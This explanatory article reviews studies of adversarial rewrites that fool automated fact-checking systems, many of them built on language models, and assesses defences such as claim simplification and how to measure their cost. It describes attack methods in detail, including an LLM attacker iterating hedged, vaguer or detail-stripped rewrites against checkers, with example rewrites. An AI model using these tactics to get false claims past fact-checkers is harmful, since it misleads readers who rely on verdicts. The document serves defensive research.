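# Defending fact-checking classifiers against rewritten claims: simplification, input perturbation and consistency checks, and what they cost

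## How rewritten claims get past fact-checking systems

Automated fact-checking systems judge whether a claim is true. A claim is a statement of one or two sentences that somebody could check against evidence. The system searches for that evidence, compares the claim with it and returns a verdict, usually "true" or "false" and in some systems also "not enough information". The verdicts can change what people do. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites evidence that warning labels make people less likely to believe and share false claims, even if they distrust fact-checkers.

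Someone who wants a false claim to circulate can reword it and submit it again, aiming to change the fact-checking system's verdict while leaving readers with the same falsehood. Such a rewording is called an adversarial rewrite. The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, the share of claims the system judged correctly before the attack that it judges wrongly afterward.

### One claim, three stages

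The claim "The Malaysian plover lays eggs on beaches which are incubated for 50 days" is false, because the parents incubate the eggs for about 30 days.

The system first works out what to look up. Older systems put the words of the claim more or less directly into a search index. In newer ones, a large language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) picks out the bird and the incubation time and writes search queries about them. The search then returns passages from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from the live web, and with luck one of them gives the figure of 30 days. A classifier or a language model then takes the claim and the passage together and decides whether the passage supports the claim. Since the claim gives 50 days and the passage gives 30, the verdict is "false".

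The plover claim comes from the experiments of Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*. Their rewrite turned the plover into "the species", the beaches into "coastal areas" and the 50 days into "approximately one and a half months". The classifier had the correct passage in front of it and still switched from "false" to "true". The comparison had become harder: it now required converting months into days and deciding how far "approximately" can stretch. In a complete system the search would probably have failed before that, since the sentence no longer names a bird. (A person who met the sentence on its own could not check it either, and that is a real difficulty with many adversarial rewrites.)

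Leite and colleagues also measured how rewriting affects the search step alone. They counted recall, the share of the needed evidence that appears in the first five results, on FEVER, a benchmark of short claims that Wikipedia can settle. Rewrites in a range of persuasive styles lowered recall by 17 percentage points for keyword search and 8 points for search by meaning. Vague wording, as in the plover example, lowered it by 54 points for keyword search and 44 for search by meaning, averaged over FEVER and FEVEROUS, a companion benchmark with longer claims that also draws evidence from tables. Searching by meaning therefore reduces the loss, but the loss is still large when a claim no longer contains specifics. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatty rewording cut one Wikipedia search tool's recall from 90% to 72.2%.

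A rewritten claim can also fool the classifier while having little effect on the search for evidence. When Leite and colleagues rewrote claims to repeat parts of their own text, keyword search lost only about 6 points of recall, but the classifier labelled 17% of the false claims as true even when given the right evidence. A defence that only repairs the search would not correct those errors.

### Changing a word or changing the sentence

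A word-level attack changes individual words or characters, for instance by substituting a synonym or swapping two letters. A sentence-level attack, which some papers call "semantic-level", rewrites the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues catalogued 38 attacks on claims, of which 22 work on words or characters and 16 on sentences.

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) explain in *CAMOUFLAGE* why word-level methods that worked well on simple text classifiers should struggle against fact-checking systems. Many of these methods look for the word whose replacement changes a classifier's probability score the most, but a commercial fact-checking service may return only a verdict, without a score, and may limit queries or charge for them. Fact-checking systems also search for evidence. A synonym that would change the output of a classifier on its own may leave the search results unchanged,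 in which case the evidence still contradicts the claim.

### Ten tries against four systems

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues tested that reasoning in the same preprint, from May 2025. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, the revised version by Bethany, Choo and colleagues, followed in April 2026. The team drew 500 claims from LIAR-New, a collection of political statements rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and reduced the ratings to true or false. One copy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, rewrote each claim. A second copy revised the first one's instructions based on the failed attempts. The attack was limited to ten queries per claim, each of which returned only "true" or "false". A rewrite counted as a success only if it also passed automatic checks on its meaning and readability.

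| System | How it searches and judges | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Google search; Qwen2-VL-72B (2024) | 71.2% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | Google search; GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 82.4% | 40.34% |
| Perplexity's Sonar system | Live web search; Sonar | 86.2% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | Keyword matching; an older system | 61.0% | 97.02% |

ClaimBuster's matcher often returned "not enough information" for a reworded claim, and the researchers counted that result as an error. Much of its 97% figure may therefore come from claims it failed to judge rather than falsehoods it labeled true. The first version's headline average of 46.92% includes ClaimBuster, while the three modern systems average about 30%.

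The accuracy figures also overstate how well the systems work. Roughly 85% of LIAR-New's claims count as false under the team's split, so a checker that always answered "false" would be more accurate than Verifact and nearly as accurate as Sonar. The success rates also combine attacks that make false claims look true with attacks that make true claims look false. Given this mix of claims, the first kind should be more common, but the published rates do not separate the two.

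Bethany and colleagues suggest that Sonar held up best because it uses live search, links search closely to comparison, and was more accurate to begin with. Four systems are too few to settle this, and the table does not fully fit the explanation. Verifact is more accurate than ICL and also uses Google search, but rewritten claims got past it more often.

The successful rewrites shared recognisable traits. They hedged more than the original claims, with words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". They were also longer, at between 132 and 159 characters compared with an average of 103, and harder to read, moving from about an eighth-grade to a college reading level. They were more predictable to a language model than the originals, which is a problem for any defence that looks for unusual text. The team never varied these traits one at a time, so it is unknown whether any one of them caused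 the wrong verdicts.

For comparison, the team ran four established word-level attacks, none of which exceeded a 3.90% success rate on the three modern systems. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4o could try its rewrites on the real target. The word-level attacks need probability scores, so the researchers tuned them on a stand-in, a RoBERTa classifier (a small language model from 2019) trained on an older PolitiFact collection. Bethany and colleagues reply that GPT-4o still reached 14.55% to 35.92% on the modern systems without the second copy to revise its instructions. But that version also had ten tries at the real target, so it had the same access advantage, and the result shows only how little the second copy mattered.

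The Bethany rates come from a single run, and no person checked whether the successful rewrites had kept their meaning; human judges only helped set the thresholds for the automatic checks. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its worst case, 78.40% of rewrites changed the verdict, but only 0.27% did so with the original falsehood intact. Those rewrites drop details by design, and the attack did not filter for meaning, so the Bethany rates should not be reduced by the same proportion. The result is still a reason to treat them as upper estimates.

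### Two independent results from 2026

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal access because its attacker also had to practise on a stand-in. GPT-4o refined each rewrite over at most ten rounds against GPT-4o-search-preview, which can search the web, and the team then tested the finished claims on three other fact-checking systems. On 1,642 claims, about half of them true, so that guessing would score about 50%, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7% for DEFAME, from 77.5% to 61.9% for HiSS and from 66.1% to 51.1% for LEMMA. Character-level changes did less damage, with a best success rate of 8.9% on DEFAME against 31.4% for the rewrites. The gap was smaller on LEMMA, at 12.1% against 18.8%. Sentence-level rewriting therefore still did better when neither attack was developed against the target system, but its lead was much smaller than in the Bethany study.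 Some of the accuracy loss may also have come from missed search results. Ou and colleagues note that their stand-in often found published fact-checks containing the original claim word for word, and a search for a reworded claim may miss them.

Leite and colleagues tested whether the rhetorical techniques of propaganda mislead fact-checking classifiers. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to rewrite claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS in fifteen persuasive styles, including slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. With the correct evidence supplied and a style picked at random, a RoBERTa classifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER and from 89.4% to 72.6% on FEVEROUS. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small language models of 2023–24, also became less accurate. On FEVER, neutral paraphrase lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only to 91.2%, while swapping in synonyms lowered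 it to 84.5%, so rewriting the whole sentence is evidently not enough by itself to cause a large drop. Changes to the claim's specifics and framing seem to matter more.

In the persuasion experiments, rewriting claims in random styles mostly caused true claims to be rejected, rather than false ones to be accepted. Given the right evidence, RoBERTa accepted only 7.0% of the false FEVER claims it had previously caught, but rejected 39.2% of the true ones it had previously accepted. When the attacker could see the classifier's probabilities and choose the most damaging of fifteen versions, the classifier accepted 75.9% of the false claims on FEVER and 43.4% on FEVEROUS. These worst-case figures may be too high, because some rewrites changed more than the style. When annotators read a sample, nearly one in ten no longer had its original truth value or could no longer be checked. Fifteen versions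 of a claim will often include one of these, and an attacker looking for the most damaging version may well choose it.

### Do newer models resist?

The models that these attack studies name inside their targets date from 2024 or earlier, except for Sonar, whose version is no later than May 2025. Ou and colleagues do not say which models ran inside HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME. None of the three studies reports an attack on a checker built on a 2026 model. Their rates could overstate or understate the current risk, because both the checkers and the models available to attackers have since improved.

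*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest recent evidence. It tested how well eleven open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, judged claims from scientific papers against a table or figure. Using a language model to polish the claims for grammar or fluency barely changed the models' accuracy, but cautious wording shifted their answers. When the evidence refuted a claim, cautious wording raised the estimated probability of the answer "supported" in all eleven models, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Inserting one cautious word raised it by 1.4 to 3.7 points.

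Part of that shift may be reasonable, since "about 13%" is easier to support than "13%". The test also had no search stage and nobody was trying to fool the models, so its results are not an attack success rate. But hedging was one of the features that distinguished successful rewrites in the Bethany study, and newer models still lean towards labelling hedged claims "supported".

### Where a defence can act

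Defences lag well behind. By the count of Liu and colleagues, published defences address 10 of the 38 known attacks on claims. Against a rewritten claim there are four places to intervene:

- Change the input. The operator simplifies, paraphrases or repairs the claim before the classifier reads it, or rewords it so that the search finds the evidence. Simplification is the defence that Bethany and colleagues tried, and it cut attack success by 40% to 65% in relative terms.
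- Vote over perturbed copies. The system makes several slightly altered versions of the claim, judges each one and returns the majority verdict.
- Flag or withhold. Suspicious wording, or different verdicts on different versions of one claim, sends the claim to a person or holds back the verdict.
- Retrain. The classifier learns from rewritten claims paired with the correct verdicts. Ou and colleagues recommend this against their own attack but did not test it.

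## How to measure a defence and its cost

Each of these defences acts on honest claims as well as rewritten ones. A simplifier that removes evasive wording from false claims also rewrites true ones, and it will damage some of them. Before switching on a defence, an operator needs to know how much evasion it prevents and how many verdicts on honest claims it spoils. Whether the defence is worth using also depends on what share of incoming claims are rewrites.

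### What the rates count

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched claims that a system judges correctly. The clean cost of a defence is the number of percentage points of clean accuracy that the operator gives up by using it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences against tampered images, uses the same definition. Written out, with the attack success rate beside it:

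- clean cost = clean accuracy without the defence − clean accuracy with it
- attack success rate = correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong ÷ correct verdicts before the attack
- accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The formula for accuracy under attack holds if rewriting never accidentally corrects a wrong verdict, and if the system handles the claims attackers pick about as well as any others. The second condition may fail, because someone spreading falsehoods submits only false claims. In that case, the calculation should start from the system's accuracy on false claims, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy.

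Suppose a checker judges 800 of 1,000 claims correctly and an attack flips 320 of those correct verdicts. The attack success rate is 40% (320 of 800), and accuracy under attack is 48% (480 of 1,000). Not all researchers use these terms this way. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) counts every wrong verdict under attack as a success, including the 200 that were already wrong, which would make the rate 52%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate, which would give 60% here instead of 48%.

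Readers can also use the formulas to check which texts a paper counted. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word-level attacks, almost certainly divides successes by the number of correctly classified texts, although it describes the divisor as "all texts attempted". One defence in it has a clean accuracy of 94.4%, an accuracy under attack of 38.6% and an attack success rate of 58.9%. Dividing by the correctly classified texts would give 59.1%, while dividing by every text would give 55.8%. The same check works on Bethany and colleagues, who calculate their margins of error for 500 claims. Their 26.56% success rate for one word-level attack on ClaimBuster is 81 out of the 305 claims that ClaimBuster had judged correctly, so the true margins are somewhat wider than the published ones.

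### What "halved" leaves out

A hypothetical defence for the invented checker cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 20% and lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 77%.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on untouched claims | 800 | 770 |
| Correct verdicts that the attack flips | 320 (40%) | 154 (20%) |
| Correct verdicts that survive the attack | 480 | 616 |

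The defence halved attack success, from 40% to 20%, a cut of 20 percentage points. Accuracy on attacked claims rose by 13.6 points, from 48% to 61.6%. The 13.6-point gain matters most to the operator, and it is the smallest of the three figures partly because the defended checker is less accurate on clean claims than the undefended one.

A relative reduction can't be interpreted without the rate it started from. A fall from 4% to 2% would also be a halving, but with the same loss of accuracy on clean claims, accuracy under attack would drop from 76.8% to 75.5%. The defence would then do harm even if every incoming claim were a rewrite.

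The apparent benefit of a defence depends on whether the drop in attack success is measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Bethany and colleagues found that simplification reduced attack success by 40% to 65% in relative terms. The 65% reduction was for ICL, where attack success fell by about 20 points to 10.57%. The 40% reduction was for ClaimBuster, which had the larger drop in points, about 39, but still failed on 58.28% of the rewritten claims.

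### How common attacks must be

Let *p* be the share of incoming claims that are adversarial rewrites. Samsinger and colleagues weight each accuracy by how often it applies:

overall accuracy = (1 − *p*) × clean accuracy + *p* × accuracy under attack

Switching the defence on loses the clean cost on the untouched claims and gains some accuracy on the attacked ones. The two effects cancel when (1 − *p*) × clean cost = *p* × gain. Solving for *p* gives

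break-even share = clean cost ÷ (clean cost + gain on attacked claims)

For the invented checker, this is 3 ÷ (3 + 13.6), or about 18%. The defence lowers overall accuracy from 78.4% to 76.2% if 5% of claims are rewrites, but raises it from 70.4% to 72.4% if 30% are.

Samsinger and colleagues study image classifiers. In their main example, a well-known defence lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and reached its break-even point when about 17% of images were attacks. They point out that neither side knows in practice how many inputs an attacker can influence, and suggest that the realistic share may be as low as 1%. They also argue that if an attacker loses almost nothing by failing, a rational one will attack everything within reach even when few attempts succeed. A defence that halves the success rate may therefore barely reduce the number of attempts.

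If 1% of claims are rewritten, the defence in the example is worthwhile only if it lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.14 points. Few experiments could detect a loss that small, since one changed verdict in a test of 500 claims is 0.2 points. If the defence spoils 25 correct verdicts in such a test and repairs 10 wrong ones, the net loss is 3 points. The 95% interval for that loss runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the break-even share of rewritten claims could be anywhere from 5% to 28%, even if the gain is known exactly. This interval comes from comparing the verdicts with and without the defence on each claim, as *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* does with its images. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the interval to about −2 to +8 points, and the test could not show whether the defence lowers accuracy at all.

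Running costs raise the break-even share further. If running the defence on one claim costs 1% of the value of correcting a wrong verdict, the numerator in the full formula of Samsinger and colleagues rises by one percentage point, and the break-even share rises from 18% to 24%. This matters for defences that judge several copies of every claim.

The loss of clean accuracy is also fixed in the formula, which may be wrong for a defence that learns from its traffic. In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), another study of image classifiers, defences trained on traffic that was half attacks lost 0.4 to 1.1 points of clean accuracy when the attacks stopped.

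### When one error costs more than another

So far every wrong verdict has counted the same. An operator may care more about a deliberate falsehood that gets through than about an ordinary mistake, perhaps because an organised campaign is ready to spread the "true" verdict. If an error on an attacked claim costs *w* times as much as an error on an untouched one, the gain counts *w* times as much:

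break-even share = clean cost ÷ (clean cost + *w* × gain on attacked claims)

With *w* = 5, the invented defence is worth using once about 4% of claims are rewrites. With *w* = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 31%. The lower weight might suit an operator who puts warning labels on posts and would lose users' trust by labelling honest ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are rare and errors on them do little harm.

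A single figure for the loss of accuracy on unaltered claims can also hide which kind of error increased. A three-point drop could mean that, out of every 1,000 unaltered claims, the classifier now labels 30 more true ones "false" or 30 more false ones "true", and an operator would rarely consider these equally bad. If a defence withholds some verdicts, the loss also has to include the unaltered claims left without one.

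### Did the rewrite keep the falsehood?

These calculations all depend on the attack success rate, which is reliable only if someone has checked that the rewrites keep the meaning of the original claims. If a rewrite replaces the false date in a claim with the right one, the system should answer "true", but a simple count of changed verdicts would still record a successful attack.

AtomEval, an evaluation method by Cen and colleagues, is meant to filter out such cases. One example is the false claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The correct year, according to the evidence, is 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite changed the year to 2007 and added a rumour about 2005, while GPT-4.1's kept 2010 and attributed it to insider reports. Both rewrites changed the checker's verdict, but only GPT-4.1's still made the false claim.

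AtomEval splits the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities, negations or the word "only". It turns each statement back into a short sentence, and a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, checks whether the rewrite still implies that sentence. Separate rules compare dates, quantities and words of exclusion. The rewrite passes only if it preserves every original statement, though it may add new material. The corrected success rate uses the usual denominator but counts only changed verdicts whose rewrites passed.

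Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways. They then tested the rewrites on two checkers, one built on Gemma-7B and one on BERT (a small language model from 2018). The checkers always had the same evidence, and the rewriting models got no feedback from the checkers. The table shows four of the twenty combinations of rewriting model, rewriting method and checker. The middle column shows results after a common safeguard, which discards rewrites that score below 0.65 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

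| Rewriting | Checker | Attack success rate | After the similarity filter | After AtomEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 40.27% | 2.13% |
| Complex restatement, Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 15.11% |
| Complex restatement, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 51.66% |
| Unsupported detail added, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 11.18% | 11.18% | 11.18% |

There is no standard discount to apply to published success rates, because the share of apparent successes that kept the falsehood varies between models. Across all twenty combinations, the share was 642 of 2,644, or about 24%, but it was 49% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for Mistral-7B. On complex restatements against BERT, Mistral-7B looks like the stronger attacker on the raw counts, but GPT-4.1 is more than three times as successful when counting only the successes that kept the falsehood.

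The similarity filter removed few of the invalid rewrites by GPT-4.1. It uses the same similarity model as one of the checks in the Bethany study, at a slightly stricter threshold. Bethany and colleagues also applied a second similarity measure and asked GPT-4o whether each rewrite kept the core assertion, which should have caught more. But judging whole sentences can also let invalid rewrites through. When Cen and colleagues skipped the splitting step and judged validity directly, they accepted 69.5% of a sample in which human annotators had accepted 45%.

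The full method accepted 52.5% of that sample and agreed with the annotators on 87.5% of the 400 pairs. The published rates imply that it accepted about 40 of 220 invalid rewrites and rejected about 10 of 180 valid ones. These errors can't be spread evenly over the kinds of attack. If AtomEval accepted 18% of invalid rewrites for every kind, about 53 of Mistral-7B's 294 detail-removing successes against Gemma-7B would have passed even if all of them were invalid, but only one did. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a judge's error rates separately for each attack method and each target, because differences in those rates alone can make two attacks appear to differ.

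A small follow-up supports the idea that the rewrites had fooled the checkers by changing the facts. Cen and colleagues took 40 successful but invalid rewrites and used GPT-4.1 to restore the original falsehood in each with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed AtomEval, but only 9 still fooled the checker.

AtomEval's test is strict, however. One false claim says that the television series *Danger UXB* is a desk. Cen and colleagues count a rewrite that calls it "a piece of furniture" as failed because it is less specific, even though it is still false. A vaguer false political claim may serve the person spreading it just as well, so AtomEval's figures could understate the practical harm. The figures also come from tests of small checkers on short English claims, with the evidence already supplied.

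Excluding invalid rewrites can make a defence look either more or less effective. In the invented example, the attack flipped 320 verdicts without the defence and 154 with it. Suppose 100 of the 320 flips came from invalid rewrites. If the defence stopped all 100, it cut the attack's real successes only from 220 to 154. If it stopped none of them, it cut real successes from 220 to 54. Researchers therefore need to check validity both with and without the defence.

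An older alternative avoids a pass-or-fail test of meaning. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. They objected that nobody can say which similarity threshold guarantees that a text keeps its correct label. Their score for a rewrite is

BODEGA score = changed verdict (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

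with both similarities between 0 and 1. The character term depends on how many letters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. That suits misspellings and word swaps, but it marks down a faithful rewrite of a whole sentence simply for using different words.

A high BODEGA score doesn't guarantee a valid attack. The attacks in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) scored 0.76 to 0.82 on the fact-checking task, and nearly all of them succeeded. Human raters who read a sample of the rewrites from that task judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

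### Chance and the controls for a fair test

Systems that use live search or a language model can give different verdicts on the same claim from one run to the next, which helps an attacker who can try several times. Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect in jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised method in an earlier comparison reached 88%, although with a different judge.

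Fact-checking can have the same problem. If a checker gave a wrong verdict on an unchanged claim 3% of the time, at random, ten submissions would produce at least one wrong verdict for 26% of claims. Real errors probably cluster on borderline claims, which would lower that figure. The Bethany study made ten tries per claim, but its margins of error don't include this variation between runs.

Random variation can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose researchers collect 100 rewrites that fooled a checker once, but only 85 would fool it again without a defence. If 50 of the 100 fail with the defence on, it has stopped only 35 of them, because the other 15 would have failed anyway.

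Leaving aside attackers who adapt to the defence, a fair test needs four controls:

- **Untouched claims:** Run the defence on true and false claims that nobody has rewritten, since the clean cost can't be calculated without them.
- **Failed as well as successful rewrites:** Include the rewrites that the checker originally caught, because a defence that alters the text may help some of them through.
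- **A repeat run without the defence:** Submit the same rewrites to the undefended checker again, to find out how many would have failed the second time by chance.
- **A plain paraphrase:** Put neutral rewordings of the same claims through the checker with and without the defence, to separate the effect of hostile rewriting from that of any change in wording.

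## Simplifying the claim before it is checked

The rewrites that fooled the four systems in the Bethany study were longer, harder to read and more hedged than the original claims. An operator can try to reverse those changes by having a language model restate each incoming claim in plain words before the fact-checking system searches for evidence and reaches a verdict. When Bethany and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate fell on all four systems. But they tested only rewrites that had already worked, and they did not measure how simplification affects honest claims.

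### What the successful rewrites looked like

The table gives averages for the original claims and for the rewrites that fooled each system. Character edits are added, deleted or replaced letters. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model used here is GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

| Text | Length in characters | Flesch Reading Ease | Perplexity | Character edits |
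|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 103 | 64.4 | 207 | – |
| Rewrites that fooled ICL | 159 | 39.9 | 73 | 86 |
| Rewrites that fooled Verifact | 155 | 39.6 | 101 | 85 |
| Rewrites that fooled Perplexity's Sonar system | 148 | 43.3 | 89 | 83 |
| Rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster | 132 | 43.5 | 111 | 70 |

The rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals. They changed least on ClaimBuster, which fits with its failing on almost any rewording. Direct words such as "says", "people" and "because" were more typical of the originals, and hedges such as "might" and "some" were more typical of the rewrites. The grammatical structure changed too. The researchers compared parse trees, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases, and found distances of 0.31 to 0.33 between originals and rewrites. They give no figure for ordinary paraphrases, so it is hard to tell whether that is a lot.

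These averages do not show whether added complexity helped the rewrites fool the classifier. The attacking model had instructions to add subtle complexity, so some increase was likely whether or not it helped. The researchers compared the successful rewrites only with the originals, not with failed rewrites. In the 2025 version of the study, Bethany and Chiang follow one attack through several rounds, and a heavily hedged rewrite in it still received the correct verdict.

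### What the readability score measures

The defence aims at the drop in Flesch Reading Ease, a score on which higher numbers mean easier text. Microsoft's *Understand readability scores* recommends 60 to 70 for most documents and gives the formula:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

The invented claim "The city closed four public schools last year" has 8 words and 10 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × 1.25, or 93.0. A more convoluted version scores far lower.

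| Version | Words | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city closed four public schools last year. | 8 | 10 | 93.0 |
| Last year, the city reportedly discontinued operations at four of its public schools. | 13 | 24 | 37.5 |
| Last year, the city discontinued operations at four of its public schools. | 12 | 20 | 53.7 |

Deleting the word "reportedly" raises the score by 16 points. A long word counts heavily in a one-sentence text, and hedges tend to be long words. A rise in the score therefore doesn't show whether a simplifier made the sentence structure simpler or just removed a qualifier.

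The score also doesn't measure meaning. Changing "four" to "six" in the plain version would leave the score at 93.0. Dropping "public" would raise it to 103, even though whether the claim is true could depend on that word.

Most of the fall in the Bethany rewrites probably came from longer words. The rewrites that fooled ICL were about 56 characters longer than the originals, or roughly nine words. If the number of sentences stayed the same, those extra words would explain only about 9 of the 24 points lost.

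### The simplifier and its results

Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simplifier and gave it four instructions:

- keep the exact meaning and the facts
- remove unnecessary complexity and ambiguous qualifiers
- use simple, direct language
- keep the sentence natural

These instructions should remove "reportedly" from the convoluted school claim and turn "discontinued operations at" into "closed". The checker would then receive something close to the plain version. The simplified text replaces the claim, so the system uses it both to search for evidence and to compare against that evidence. The defence doesn't require retraining the checker or having access to its internals, so a customer of a commercial service could add it too.

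Simplification is also cheap. The researchers quote GPT-4o prices of $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). At those prices, a call with 300 tokens in and 40 out would cost about a fifth of a cent.

| System | Flesch score, rewrite → simplified | Attack success before | Attack success after | Fall in points | Successful rewrites stopped |
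|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 39.9 → 52.9 | 30.35% | 10.57% | 19.8 | 65% |
| Verifact | 39.6 → 53.3 | 40.34% | 20.77% | 19.6 | 49% |
| Perplexity's Sonar system | 43.3 → 55.0 | 19.95% | 10.43% | 9.5 | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 43.5 → 55.7 | 97.02% | 58.28% | 38.7 | 40% |

Simplifying restored a little over half of the lost readability on every system. The simplified claims still read at a late high school level in the US, compared with about eighth grade for the originals. Verifact still gave the wrong verdict on one in five of the claims it had judged correctly.

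GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, and a model may be unusually good at reversing its own rewrites. The study includes no rewrites by another model or by a person, so it is unclear how well the simplifier would work on them.

### Why it might work

Bethany and colleagues explain the differences between systems by the stage at which each one fails. In their account, complex wording mainly disrupts the comparison between the claim and the evidence. ICL was failing at that stage, so it gained most from simplification. ClaimBuster was failing earlier, at its keyword search, which simplification cannot repair. They acknowledge that these attributions are correlational, because they inferred the stage from the kind of change and from which systems it hurt.

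The results fit this account only loosely. The rewrites that fooled Verifact were as hard to read as those that fooled ICL, and simplifying them raised their readability scores slightly more. But simplification stopped 49% of the rewrites that fooled Verifact, compared with 65% for ICL. That difference is probably too large to be sampling error, and readability doesn't explain it. The two systems did gain almost the same number of percentage points.

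ClaimBuster's smaller relative gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% interval for the share of successful rewrites stopped is about 34% to 46% for ClaimBuster and 38% to 58% for Sonar, so the two may not differ at all. If ClaimBuster's problem was its search, the fall of 39 points suggests that plainer wording did help the search, perhaps by restoring some of the original keywords.

Because the simplified text goes to both stages, this experiment can't show which of them benefited. A researcher could find out by simplifying the claim for the search only, and then for the comparison only. Another useful test would be to have GPT-4o reword the same rewrites without simplifying them, because the attack had found one particular wording that fooled the checker, and any new wording might have undone much of the damage.

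### What a simplifier cannot put back

A simplifier sees only the rewrite. It can delete a hedge that the attacker added, but it doesn't know what the attacker took out.

Bethany and Chiang publish nine successful rewrites, including one that simplification could undo and two that it would not. In the first, the original claim was that carbon dioxide is not a pollutant, which the dataset counts as true. The rewrite said that it is "generally not considered" one, and the verdict switched to "false". Deleting the qualifier restores the original claim. In the second, the false claim that a Virginia law barred sheriffs from having military equipment became a claim about a proposal to restrict such equipment. In the third, the false claim that a member of Congress had faked being arrested became the claim that she had given the impression of being handcuffed when she was not. A simplifier that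 follows its instruction to keep the meaning would not restore the original claim in either of these two cases.

Results from Cen and colleagues suggest that rewrites often lose details, at least when they no longer make the original false claim. Among the rewrites that fooled their Gemma-7B checker, they examined those that no longer made that claim. In every combination of rewriting method and model with at least five such cases, 67% to 99% had deleted, weakened or generalised a detail on which the truth of the claim depended. These percentages do not carry over to the Bethany rewrites, because the study used FEVER claims and different attacks. But when a rewrite has lost such a detail, simplifying the language cannot restore it.

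Simplification should work better when the attacker keeps the falsehood and surrounds it with other material. When GPT-4.1 restated claims in a more complex form, 61% of the rewrites that fooled Gemma-7B and kept the falsehood also added material that the evidence did not support, and 36% added material that it did support. A simplifier could remove some of these additions, although Cen and colleagues did not test this.

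In a fourth published example from Bethany and Chiang, two of the simplifier's instructions conflict. The original is the false claim that "they" passed the flu off as COVID-19 and will do the same with other diseases. The rewrite says that there is a "narrative" to this effect and that some people are worried about it. Taken literally, that may well be true. A simplifier that keeps the exact meaning should write something like "Some people say that flu cases were counted as COVID-19", and "true" would then be a defensible verdict. If it removes "some people say", it restores the false claim, which the checker can reject.

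The experiment would count the second outcome as a success for the defence, even though the simplifier had broken its first instruction. An operator might also welcome it, because readers of the hedged version may come away believing the rumour. But the same deletion can turn a careful true claim into one that the evidence does not support. Neither version of the study reports a check on whether the simplified claims kept their meaning, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from such deletions.

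### What the test left out

Bethany and Chiang write that they applied the simplifier to successful attacks. The 2026 version by Bethany and colleagues is less explicit about this, but the results are identical, and the readability scores before simplification match the averages for successful rewrites. Because the attacks had already succeeded, simplification could lower the success rate but not raise it.

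The size of the possible error depends on how many claims were used to calculate the percentages. Sonar's published accuracy implies 431 correct verdicts out of 500, and its attack success rate of 19.95% corresponds to 86 of those 431. The rate after simplification, 10.43%, does not correspond to any whole number of claims out of 431. The only total up to 500 that matches both rates is 441, with 88 successes before simplification and 46 after. The same arithmetic for the other systems gives the following counts.

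| System | Correct before the attack, from published accuracy | Correct before the attack, from the defence results | Successful rewrites before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 356 | 369 | 112 → 39 |
| Verifact | 412 | 414 | 167 → 86 |
| Perplexity's Sonar system | 431 | 441 | 88 → 46 |
| ClaimBuster | 305 | 302 | 293 → 176 |

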